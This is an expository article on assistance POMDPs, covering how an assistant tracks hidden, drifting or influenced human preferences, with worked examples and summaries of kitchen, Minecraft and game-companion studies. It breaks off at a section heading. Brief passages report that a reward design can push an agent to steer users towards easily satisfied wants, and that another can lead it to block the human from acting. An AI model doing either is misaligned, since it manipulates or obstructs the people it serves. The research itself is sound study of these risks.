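# Assistance POMDPs with hidden and changing human preferences

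## The model: an assistant, a hidden preference, and a preference that changes

An assistance POMDP is a mathematical model of an AI agent that works for a person but cannot directly observe what that person wants. POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the agent receives only signals of the true state of the world. In the assistance version, the person's preferences are part of that hidden state, and the agent's reward depends on how those preferences value the outcome. The agent therefore has to learn what the person wants while helping them. For example, a kitchen robot may have to start chopping before it can tell which dish the cook wants to make.

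The idea entered AI safety research because people are bad at writing down objectives for machines. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a robot whose only aim is to maximise the human's reward, but which starts out uncertain about what that reward is. In their definition, the human's preference is set before the interaction starts and does not change during it.

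People's preferences can change, though. A cook may stop wanting soup, and a listener may come to like whatever a music service keeps playing. An agent that assumes a fixed preference will treat the cook's change of mind as a mistake, or average it with all the earlier evidence, and it cannot represent its own influence on the listener's taste. Allowing the preference to change in the model fixes these problems but requires new assumptions about how it changes.

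### The parts of a POMDP

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce the POMDP with the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. They start from a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A POMDP adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. One can read γ as the probability, at each step, that the interaction continues.

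Because the agent never sees the state, it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state given everything the agent has done and observed so far. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a properly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, so no further detail of the history would raise the agent's expected reward. A policy is then a rule that maps beliefs to actions.

Their smallest example is a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The other cells look alike, and the robot's moves go the wrong way one time in ten. A robot that is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells tries to move east and does not see the goal. Its belief becomes 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief for the fourth cell rises to 0.736. The robot's actions change the hidden variable,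 which is unobjectionable here because the variable is the robot's own position. The same term in the transition function becomes contentious when the hidden variable is a person's preference.

Kaelbling and colleagues also stress that the framework does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. Stopping to ask the way takes time, and a robot that crashes into a wall learns that it has reached a dead end. This matters for assistance because, once a preference is part of the state, a single question can both reveal the user's preference and change it, and nothing in the formalism distinguishes the two effects.

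### From a two-player game to an assistance POMDP

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model assistance as a two-player game between a human and a robot. In each round, both observe the world state s, choose actions a_H and a_R, and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The preference parameter θ determines the reward function. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior probabilities of its values. θ can be almost anything that encodes a goal, such as a recipe, a blueprint or, in an example from *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the set of tests that a piece of code should pass.

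Researchers turn this game into a POMDP in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for the best pair of policies, one for each player. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players can see, picks the robot's action, and gives the human a rule such as "if you want a sandwich, reach for bread; if you want soup, reach for tomatoes". The coordinator faces a single-agent POMDP whose hidden state has |S| · |Θ| values, one for each combination of world state and preference. So some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

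The coordinator's problem takes a lot of computation because there are so many rules to consider. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking task in which each player can add one of three ingredients or nothing, so each has four actions. With two recipes, the coordinator chooses among 4² × 4 = 64 combinations at every step. With ten recipes, it chooses among 4¹⁰ × 4, or more than four million. Malik and colleagues remove this exponential factor by computing the human's best reply to each of the robot's plans instead of listing all the rules.

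The other route fixes the human. Suppose the person's behaviour follows a known rule π_H(a_H | s, θ), the probability of each human action given the situation and the preference. The person then becomes part of the environment, like the weather or a slippery floor, and the agent is the only decision-maker left. Laidlaw and colleagues, who credit the equivalence to Shah and colleagues' work of 2020, call the resulting problem an assistance POMDP. Solving it means finding the assistant's best response to that particular human. Its parts are these:

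| Part | In an assistance POMDP |
|---|---|
| State | The world state s together with the preference parameter θ; the agent sees s and not θ |
| Actions | The agent's own actions a_R |
| Transition | How the world responds to both parties' actions, and how θ moves |
| Observations | The new world state and whatever the person did or answered |
| Observation function | The human model π_H |
| Reward | The person's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) |
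| Discount | γ, as before |

The agent does not observe its reward. If it did, each reward would give it more information about θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a person whose behaviour is fixed as part of the environment has no incentive to teach. In the full game the person does have that incentive, and Malik and colleagues found solutions in which the person deliberately takes a worse action because it is a clearer hint. A person who reasons about what the assistant will conclude does not follow a rule that depends on s and θ alone. Malik and colleagues offer a compromise in which the chance of each human action depends on its long-run value, which already takes the assistant's plan into account. A common version is Boltzmann rationality, where the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · Q). Q is the action's value and β measures how reliably the person picks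 the better action. If A is worth one unit more than B, a person with a β of about 1.39 picks A four times in five. The rest of the time the person picks B, the worse action under θ, and such departures are called human noise.

Everything the agent learns about θ depends on this human model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the robot's belief depends on the entire human policy as well as the observed action, because the policy sets how likely that action was under each θ. A click from a careful user is therefore stronger evidence than the same click from a careless one. An assistant with a bad human model can leave the person worse off than having no assistant. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) reports simulations in which the human is still learning which of several options gives the highest reward.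 An assistant with the correct model of that learning reduced losses for most of the simulated learners. When the assistant instead assumed that the human already knew the best option and only occasionally chose another by mistake, the pair could do worse than the human alone.

### Constant, drifting and influenced preferences

With the human model in place, what remains is to say how θ gets from one step to the next. There are three forms.

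A constant preference has P(θ′ | θ) = 1 if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise. Malik and colleagues include this in their transition function as an indicator that θ and θ′ are equal.

A drifting preference changes according to P(θ′ | θ) = D(θ′ | θ), where D may spread probability over many new values. D does not depend on the agent's action or on anything else the agent can affect.

An influenced preference has P(θ′ | θ, s, a_R). What the person wants next depends on what the agent does now.

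Each form contains the one before it as a special case. If tastes depend on the world state and the agent changes that state, the agent influences the preference, even if a_R is missing from the formula and the change looks like drift. For example, an assistant that serves a mid-morning snack changes the person's appetite for lunch. Modellers also have some choice about what to include in θ. A user who wants A on weekdays and B at weekends has a constant preference if the model includes the calendar, and a changing one if it does not. Modellers need a changing θ for changes in preference that the recorded situation does not explain.

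The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not apply as stated when θ changes. Its coordinator argument relies on the human receiving private information only once, by observing θ at the start, but a changing θ gives the human new private information at every step. An assistance POMDP avoids this problem because its human follows a fixed rule, so there is no human strategy to solve for.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, return to the two-player game and let the preference change every round. The whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the preference drifts in a way neither player can alter, and they assume nothing about the speed or law of that drift. They give learning algorithms for both players whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, of what the best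 fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false. Their assistant sees its reward after each round, which an assistance POMDP does not allow. They also prove fundamental limits on learning to assist when an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds. These limits do not rule out learning when the assistant influences the preference, since an adversary trying to defeat the learner is much harsher than a listener whose taste is shaped by a music service, but a guarantee proved for drift cannot simply be carried over to that case.

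The influenced form also makes the objective harder to define. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes this problem as a dynamic-reward MDP, which replaces the single reward function with a family of reward functions R_θ. The same event can have different values under θ and θ′, so the agent's designer must decide which moment's preference should count. The simplest choice is to score each step by the preference the person holds at that step, but this rewards the agent for steering the person towards wants that are easy to satisfy. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence of this kind.

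### Tracking the preference: predict, then correct

At every time step, an agent with a belief about θ updates that belief in two stages. By convention, θ changes first, and the person then acts on its new value.

Predict: predicted(θ′) = the sum over all θ of P(θ′ | θ, a_R) × b(θ).

Correct: b′(θ′) = π_H(observed action | s, θ′) × predicted(θ′), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

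This is the general belief update of Kaelbling and colleagues, split into a prediction step and a correction step. The three forms of transition appear only in the prediction step. If the preference is constant, this step leaves the belief unchanged. If the preference drifts, the step spreads the belief out, because an old observation is weaker evidence of what the person wants now. If the agent influences the preference, the result depends on the agent's last action. The correction step applies Bayes' rule with the human model as the likelihood.

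Suppose a user wants either A or B. At each step, the user switches to the other option with probability 0.1, whatever the agent does, and then gives a signal that is correct with probability 0.8. The agent starts with belief 0.5 in A, and accounting for a possible switch leaves it at 0.5. An A signal then raises the belief to 0.80. Before the next signal, the agent again accounts for a possible switch, which lowers the belief to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. A second A signal raises it to 0.8 × 0.74 / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26) ≈ 0.92.

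Further A signals add less and less, and the belief settles into a cycle of 0.964 after each signal and 0.872 before the next. If the preference were constant, every A signal would multiply the odds of A by four. Five in a row would bring the belief to 0.999, and ten would bring it to within one in a million of certainty.

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, explain where the ceiling comes from. To study how people make perceptual judgements, they derived the exact rule for updating beliefs about a two-state source that switches at a fixed rate. Their rule expresses the belief as a log-odds score. Each signal adds to the score, and between signals the rule moves it back towards zero. However strong the past evidence, the log-odds of the prediction cannot exceed log[(1 − H)/H], where H is the switch rate. With H = 0.1, the limit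 is a probability of 0.9, and the prediction of the two-option user's agent stays below that limit because its signals are right only 80 per cent of the time.

The ceiling affects when the agent should act. Suppose serving the option the user wants earns 1, serving the other earns −9, and doing nothing earns 0. The agent should then serve A only if its belief in A is above 0.9. With a constant preference, two A signals are enough (0.94), and the agent could then serve A forever without observing the user again. With the switching user, an agent that has to act before the next signal arrives should never serve anything, because its prediction never exceeds 0.872. If it can wait for a fresh signal first, it can serve A from the second consecutive A signal. Without signals, the belief moves a fifth of the way back to 0.5 at every step, so 0.964 decays to about 0.65 in five steps.

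Many preferences are matters of degree, such as how warm a room should be or how much detail an answer should contain. These are usually modelled as a random walk, in which θ changes at each step by a random amount with mean zero and variance v (the drift variance), and the agent sees θ plus noise with variance σ² (the signal variance). When the drift and the noise both follow a bell curve, the Kalman filter gives the exact belief update. Psychologists fit the same filter to how people learn from rewards, and *Impaired Adaptive Learning in Chronic Pain Contributes to Apathy* uses it in this form. The agent keeps an estimate of θ and a variance w for that estimate. Prediction leaves the estimate unchanged and raises the variance to w + v. Correction moves the estimate a fraction k of the way towards the new signal, where k, the gain, equals (w + v)/(w + v + σ²), and lowers the variance to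 (1 − k)(w + v).

Suppose the drift variance is 1, the signal variance is 2, and the agent starts out quite uncertain, with w = 9. The first three gains are then 0.83, 0.57 and 0.52. The predicted variance quickly settles at 2, which gives a gain of 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 and an updated variance of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Drift raises the variance back to 2 at the next prediction. From then on the agent moves its estimate halfway to each new signal, so the last three signals together carry seven eighths of the weight. Without drift, the gain would have kept shrinking towards zero, and the estimate would have approached the plain average of all signals received.

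A similar contrast appears in algorithms that do not compute beliefs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) analyses a method for inferring a reward function from behaviour, including when the reward occasionally jumps according to a Markov chain. The algorithm does not use a model of that chain. It can track the jumps because its step size is constant, whereas algorithms for a fixed target usually decrease theirs. Someone still has to choose the step size, which plays the role of the Kalman gain.

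### When the assumed rate of change is wrong

So far the agent has known how fast the preference changes. In practice, a designer guesses the rate or estimates it from data. The two-option user from earlier has a true switch rate of 0.1. The table shows the agent's belief in A for various assumed rates, first after a long run of A signals and then after each consecutive B signal.

| Assumed switch rate | Before the next signal | After one B | After two Bs | After three Bs |
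|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.949 | 0.796 | 0.485 |
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.872 | 0.629 | 0.275 | 0.105 |
| 0.4 | 0.568 | 0.247 | 0.170 | 0.161 |

An agent that assumes too little change is slow to update and overconfident. It needs three B signals instead of two to favour B, and before any B signal arrives it puts the chance that the user now wants B at 1.3 per cent, when the correct figure is 12.8 per cent. If it assumes no change at all, then after a hundred A signals it needs a hundred B signals to consider A and B equally likely again.

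An agent that assumes too much change overreacts to single signals. If it assumes a change rate of 0.4, one B signal makes it favor B after any number of A signals, although one signal in five is wrong even when the user's preference has not changed. Glaze and colleagues describe the same trade-off between identifying a steady source and detecting a change, and find it most severe when each piece of evidence is weak.

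In the random walk, underestimating the drift can increase the error more than overestimating it. With the true drift variance still at 1 and the signal variance at 2, an agent with the right assumptions has an error variance of 1. An agent that assumes a tenth of the true drift settles on a gain of 0.2. Its actual error variance is 2, double the best possible, while its own formula gives 0.4. An agent that assumes ten times the true drift settles on a gain of 0.85 and an error variance of about 1.5. However high the guess, the agent does no worse than if it copied the latest signal, which has an error variance of 2. But as the assumed drift goes to zero, the error grows without bound. On these numbers, a designer who is unsure how fast a user changes should lean towards too fast, at least where the damage depends on the average squared error. The case for this is weaker where each change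 of course is itself harmful or annoying, because an agent that assumes fast drift reacts more to each signal.

Some people also seem to act as if average rewards were changing when they are fixed. *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration* uses a Kalman filter that allows for drift to model choices in a task whose average rewards stayed constant, because this mismatch can capture a tendency to overweight the most recent outcomes.

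The settled gain depends only on the ratio of drift variance to the signal's noise variance. *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* therefore fixes the noise variance at 1 and estimates the drift relative to it. An agent can set its gain too high either by overestimating the drift or by underestimating the noise. *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity* treats the two as rival explanations of a surprising observation. The agent should learn quickly if the true value has moved and slowly if the observation was merely noisy.

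A long record of signals can separate noise from changes in the preference, though a single surprising signal cannot. In the random walk, the differences between successive signals have variance v + 2σ². Neighbouring differences have covariance −σ², because the noise in the signal they share is added to one and subtracted from the other. With the numbers above, the variance is 5 and the covariance is −2. The negative of the covariance gives the noise variance σ², and subtracting 2σ² from the variance of the differences gives the drift variance v. People do something similar intuitively. Glaze and colleagues asked 48 subjects to guess which of two sources had produced each data point, and varied the switch rate between blocks of trials without telling them. For 43 of the subjects, a model whose assumed switch rate varied between blocks fitted the choices better than one with a fixed rate,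 though the subjects adjusted imperfectly.

The calculation assumes that noise is independent from one step to the next, but a person's mistakes often aren't. If someone picks the wrong menu item every morning out of habit, the error is constant, so neither the variance nor the covariance of the differences will reveal it.

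## Kitchen and Minecraft assistants: the goal is hidden but fixed

The simplest assistance POMDPs keep θ constant. The person picks a goal and pursues it to the end, and the assistant only has to work out which goal it is. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proposed such a model in 2007, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, and called it an assistant POMDP. Their longer 2014 version, with the same title, uses the name hidden-goal MDP.

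### How a hidden-goal MDP works

At the start of each episode the user draws a goal g from a finite set, such as the dishes they might cook or the folders they might want to open. The user and the assistant then take turns. The user follows a policy π(a | s, g), which need not be optimal, and the assistant may act or pass. The episode ends when either of them reaches a goal state. All rewards reflect the user's point of view, so the assistant's task is to make reaching the goal as easy as possible for the user.

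Fern and colleagues describe this as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, that share a set of states. The assistant is in one of these MDPs but does not know which. The goal does not change during the episode and the assistant cannot affect it, so the belief update consists only of the correction step, with π as the human model.

To choose an action, the assistant solves the planning problem for each goal separately. This gives Q_g(s, a), the expected cost of taking action a when the goal is g and the assistant acts optimally afterwards. It then averages these costs over its belief,

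H(s, a) = the sum over all g of P(g) × Q_g(s, a),

and takes the action with the lowest average. The rule is myopic: it assumes that all doubt about the goal will disappear after the next action, so the assistant never does anything just to find out what the user wants. Fern and colleagues argue that this often costs little, because someone who is pursuing a goal soon gives it away. While several dishes are still likely, the rule often tells the assistant to pass.

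The assistant also has to learn how its user behaves. It starts by assuming the user is Boltzmann-rational, represents that assumption as a number of imaginary observations, and adds real observations after every episode. The user's last action reveals the goal, so the assistant can label all of the user's actions in that episode with that goal. These labels are right only if the user had the same goal throughout the episode. If a cook fetched stock to make soup and then switched to making a salad, the assistant would wrongly learn that people fetch stock when they want salad.

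### The doorman and the kitchen

Fern and colleagues tested the model on two computer games with 12 graduate students in computer science, who each played in a single session.

In the doorman game, the user crosses a grid of 49 squares to collect something, such as wood or gold. Each square has four doors, and a door has to be open before the user can walk through it. Either the user or the assistant can open a door, which closes after one time step. In each trial the system showed the user a goal and picked one of two versions of the assistant at random. One version estimated costs by simulating the user with its latest learned policy, and it saved 55 per cent of the user's actions. The other used a fixed default model of the user and saved 51 per cent. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. Even the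 assistant that knew the goal could not have saved every action, because the user always opened the first door.

The kitchen game has eight recipes and six ingredients on two shelves, and only one shelf can be open at a time. The cook can fetch the ingredients in any order but must mix them before heating them. The assistant can do anything the cook can, except pour ingredients into the bowl or put them back on the shelf. Fern and colleagues ruled out pouring because nobody can undo it. The game has about 140,000 states, according to a companion paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance – Evaluation, Open Problems and Extensions* (2006). That was too many to solve exactly, so both versions of the assistant used the default model of the user. The version that ran simulations saved 64 per cent of the cook's actions. The version without simulations saved only 54 per cent, because it tended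 to wait until one recipe was far more likely than the rest.

These savings are measured against the calculated performance of a perfect player without help. Nobody played unassisted, so the experiments do not measure how much the assistant changed the way the students would have played. Fern and colleagues think the figures understate the savings, since real players take detours.

They also tested whether looking further ahead would help, this time with simulated users. In the doorman game, a search three steps deep raised the savings from 54 to 62 per cent, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen it made almost no difference. The search planned with the exact policy that the simulated users followed, an advantage it would not have with real people. So in these games the myopic rule gets most of the available benefit.

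A third test used records of 810 requests to open or save a file on a real desktop, in a hierarchy of 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions whenever the user ignored them. A simulated user needed 1.23 clicks per request, compared with 1.37 for an existing tool that made its suggestions only once and left out folders the user had never visited.

### How many mistakes a myopic assistant can make

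*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) proves that optimal assistance is PSPACE-complete in a hidden-goal MDP, where the user's goal is fixed but the assistant cannot see it. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. General POMDPs are just as hard. They drop to an easier class, the NP-complete problems, when every action has only one possible outcome, but hidden-goal MDPs do not, because the user can still act at random.

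The proof constructs a user from a logical formula, with each clause as a possible goal. The user and the assistant take turns setting variables to true or false, with the user choosing at random, and the assistant earns a reward if the user's secret clause comes out true. To guarantee the reward, the assistant must be able to respond to whatever the user chooses in a way that makes every clause true. Deciding whether it can do this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The user's actions reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late. Fern and Tadepalli call such cases pathological, and they then looked for a model of users who are easier to help.

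Their helper-action MDP pairs each user action with a helper action, such as opening the door that the user is about to walk through. If the helper action suits the user's goal, the user accepts the help and earns a bonus of 1. If not, the user ignores it and carries on without penalty. The doorman game fits this description, but the kitchen does not, because the cook cannot ignore what the assistant has done.

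Finding the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple policy has bounded expected regret, where regret is the reward lost by not knowing the goal. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the user has done, weighted by their original probabilities, and offers the help that suits the goals with the greatest total weight. An assistant that knew the goal would have every offer accepted, so the regret equals the number of offers the user rejects. Fern and Tadepalli proved that the expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures in bits how uncertain the goal is at the start.

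Suppose there are eight equally likely goals, which gives an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the assistant makes an offer that suits five of them and the user rejects it, those five are ruled out and three remain. If the best available offer suits only three goals, the user rejects it and does something else. That other action cannot suit more than three goals, or the assistant would have offered help with it, so again at most three remain. Either way, a rejection rules out at least half of the remaining goals. After three rejections only one goal is left, and a fourth rejection is impossible because it would rule out the true goal. This limit does not depend on the length of the task.

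The general proof works the same way. After n rejections, the goals still on the list had a combined starting probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. The true goal g is one of them, so P(g) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ and n ≤ log₂(1/P(g)). The average of log₂(1/P(g)) over all goals is the entropy.

If one of the eight goals accounts for half of all episodes and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 2.40 bits. An assistant that wrongly treats all eight as equally likely has a bound of 3 instead. The difference of 0.60 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an assumed distribution is from the true one. Fern and Tadepalli show that an error in the prior adds exactly this divergence to the bound.

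No assistant can do much better in the worst case. If the eight goals are the end points of three successive forks in a path, any assistant guesses wrong half the time at each fork and makes 1.5 mistakes on average. Fern and colleagues proved that the myopic policy is optimal for users who have only one acceptable action in each situation.

The bound depends on users never making mistakes. If a user carelessly turns down an offer that suits their goal, the assistant permanently rules out the true goal. An assistant that allows for such mistakes can never rule out any goal completely, so the halving argument no longer works.

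### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft houses

Eight recipes is a small number of possible goals, but according to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work on assistance games had never used more than about twenty. They built a much larger test, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, in which a human and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. The goal is a complete plan of the house, which only the human can see, taken from a collection of houses that people had built in Minecraft. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them adds 1 to the score, and each incorrect one subtracts 1.

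There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, which would give an entropy of about 1,330 bits if all were equally likely. But real houses have walls, floors and roofs, so the assistant can infer a lot about the rest of a house from a few blocks. The assistant needs almost no knowledge of the goal to dig out a foundation once the human has marked its outline, but it needs precise knowledge to add the final decorations.

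Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error without planning ahead. The resulting assistant built none of the house when paired with a simulated human. Early in training, almost every block it placed was wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to do nothing. With extra training signals, it built at most 7 per cent of the house. One variant rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might get more reward by keeping the human from building.

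AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the algorithm that mastered chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move, but neither is available to an assistant because both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero's network therefore adds two outputs to AlphaZero's action probabilities and estimate of future reward. One gives a probability for each block type at every position in the finished house, and the other gives a probability for each action the human might take next.

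At each step of the search, the algorithm picks an action for the assistant and samples a human reply from the network's prediction. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted houses, then continues from the new situation. After many simulations, the assistant favours the action the search has tried most often. The true plan is available during training, so the network's predictions can be compared with the actual house and the human's actual moves. The network also has a memory of the episode so far, which serves as the belief. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the memory, the assistant stopped being useful.

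In the setting where PPO had failed, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and cut the simulated human's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when it chose actions directly from its network, without searching, so the search is useful mainly for training the network.

The simulated human had to be designed as carefully as the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models trained only to maximise reward predicted individual actions badly and completed 99 or 100 per cent of the house in ten minutes, whereas real people completed 80 per cent. A model trained to imitate the recordings predicted actions well but completed only 41 per cent, because its small errors accumulated. The best compromise used the imitation model to guide a tree search and completed 75 per cent. Assistants trained with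 the reward-maximising models performed worst when paired with other human models.

The comparison with other training methods used this compromise model. One method imitated code-completion tools: the assistant predicted the human's next action and took it when its confidence was high enough. The other, supervised fine-tuning, trained the assistant further on recordings of an expert human assistant.

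| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues did not include full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chat assistants, because single moves in a building game are hard to judge. The table therefore does not show how their method compares with the one they hope to replace.

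They then tested the assistants with 16 people. Each participant built the same house five times: once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when someone corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others that were wrong in the same way.

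The study is small, and the participants did not choose what to build. The game displayed the plan as a transparent outline, just as the doorman game showed players what to collect. Assigning the goal makes the assistant easy to score, but it also prevents both experiments from showing what happens when people change their minds.

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how their method could train chat assistants. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user and another would judge the result. The assistant would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions because it would plan for the whole conversation. But the task would stay fixed throughout the conversation. More recent work on assistance games sometimes uses smaller goal spaces. The running example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* is a block-building task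 with two possible target shapes.

### What a constant goal buys

When the goal is constant, the assistant has a fixed amount to learn. Take the two-option user from the previous section, and suppose each action shows exactly what the user wants at that moment. At the start, the assistant lacks one bit of information, which is whether the user wants A or B. If the preference never changes, the assistant can make at most one wrong offer, however long the interaction lasts.

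If the user switches with probability 0.1 at each step, every step adds new uncertainty of

−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Over 100 steps this comes to about 47 bits. This is only an illustration, since Fern and Tadepalli prove no theorem about users who switch, but it shows why their guarantee is so strong for a constant goal. One could fit the switching user into their model by treating the whole sequence of wants (A, A, B, B, A and so on) as a single goal drawn at the start. The bound would then allow about 47 rejected offers in 100 steps, though an assistant that always offered what the user had wanted at the previous step would be wrong only about ten times. Both figures keep growing as the interaction continues, so the assistant never finishes learning.

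Slower change does less damage, but a change is more likely during a long task. At a switch rate of 0.01, about 90 per cent of ten-step tasks have no switch. A Minecraft episode can last 1,500 steps, so even if the builder changed the plan only once in a thousand steps on average, 78 per cent of full-length episodes would include at least one change.

An assistant that assumes a constant goal may be unable to recover from such a change. Suppose the user with eight possible goals has rejected two offers, which leaves two goals on the assistant's list, and then switches to one of the six goals the assistant has ruled out. The assistant now gives that goal probability zero, and no later evidence can raise that probability. The user soon does something that fits neither remaining goal, which leaves the list empty.

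The 2006 companion paper describes a cook who opens one shelf after another because they don't know where the ingredients are. An assistant that assumes the cook knows the kitchen will treat each opened shelf as evidence about the recipe, so it can mistake the search for a change of mind. The paper proposes adding the cook's beliefs about the kitchen to the hidden state.

Fixing the goal g also prevents the assistant from influencing it, so the assistant can reduce the user's costs only by helping with what the user already wants. The formal model in *NOPA* (2023), which concerns home assistants, does allow for influenced preferences, because its transition function for the goal, p(g′ | g, a_H, s′), depends on the helper's action, a_H.

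Fern and colleagues wrote in 2014 that practical systems would need to model users who forget their goals or change their intentions. Their own model allows a new goal only at the start of an episode. This suits the folder assistant well, because each request to open or save a file marks the end of one goal and the start of the next. A cook who gives up on the soup halfway through doesn't signal the change, so the assistant has to infer from the cook's actions both that the goal has changed and what the new one is.

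## Game companions for players who switch subgoals

Video game players rarely stick to one goal. A player who has to kill three monsters may set off after one, then switch to another that is closer. In *CAPIR*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) built a computer-controlled partner for such players. They started from Fern and Tadepalli's model of assistance and let the goal change at any step, so the hidden θ is the player's current subtask.

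### CAPIR: a separate problem for each ghost

In the test game, Collaborative Ghostbuster, a human plays a shepherd and the computer plays a dog, and they have to destroy three ghosts in a maze. The ghosts usually run away when either player comes within four steps, and only the shepherd can shoot, at a range of three steps. Without useful help, the shepherd mostly chases ghosts around obstacles, so the dog has to cut off their escape.

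Planning for the whole game at once takes too much computation. In a maze with m free squares and n ghosts, the two players and the ghosts can be arranged in about mⁿ⁺² ways, or ten billion states with 100 squares and three ghosts. CAPIR treats the capture of each ghost as a subtask whose state records only the shepherd, the dog and that ghost, which leaves three problems of a million states each. This division can miss the best plan, which may be to herd several ghosts together and shoot them all at once, because each subtask includes only one ghost.

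Before the game starts, CAPIR solves each subtask as an MDP in which one planner moves both characters. The result is Q_i(s, a_H, a_R), the expected reward in subtask i if the shepherd makes move a_H, the dog makes move a_R, and both play perfectly from then on.

During the game, the dog updates its belief with the usual prediction and correction. For the prediction, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a player who stays with the current ghost 80 per cent of the time and switches to another 20 per cent of the time. A designer can also set a different rate for each pair of ghosts, for instance if the player has to catch them in a certain order. For the correction, CAPIR assumes a Boltzmann-rational player who counts on the dog to give the best possible reply, so the probability of a move a_H is proportional to

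exp(the maximum over a_R of Q_i(s, a_H, a_R)).

Finally, the dog picks its move by applying the kitchen assistant's averaging rule to Q_i and its current belief about which ghost the shepherd is after.

Each Q value is calculated as if the shepherd will pursue ghost i until they catch it. The dog therefore allows for changes of mind that may already have happened but does not plan for later ones.

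Nguyen (2012), in *Towards Smart Assistants in Two-Party Collaboration*, calls the general problem a Changing Goal MDP. The probability of the next goal depends on the current goal and the state of the game, and Nguyen assumes that the assistant doesn't influence it. That assumption is hard to justify if the player prefers nearby targets, because the dog can change which ghost is nearest by driving one towards the shepherd.

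Twenty graduate students played each of five levels twice, once with CAPIR controlling the dog and once with an expert from the research team, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, they rated CAPIR at least as good as the expert more than half the time, and games took about the same number of turns with either partner. On the fifth and largest level, they rated CAPIR better less than a third of the time but at least as good more than half the time, and games with CAPIR took 4.3 per cent longer on average.

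The dog did worse on the fourth level. On one route through that map, the shepherd could be heading for any of the three ghosts, and when players took it, the dog was unsure of their target for several turns. The human expert worked out the target sooner. The study did not test a dog that assumes a fixed target, so it cannot show how much the switching model contributed to the good results on the other levels.

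Nguyen later ran the system with scripted players, replacing the ghosts with wolves. One script kept the same wolf as its target with probability 0.9 at each step. CAPIR cooperated well with the players when there were up to five wolves. With ten or twenty, a dog that planned approximately for the whole game scored slightly higher, though it needed a second per move and CAPIR needed less than a millisecond. Nguyen explains that when there are many targets, the same moves suit several of them, so the player's behaviour reveals less about which one the player is pursuing.

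### One odd move or a new target

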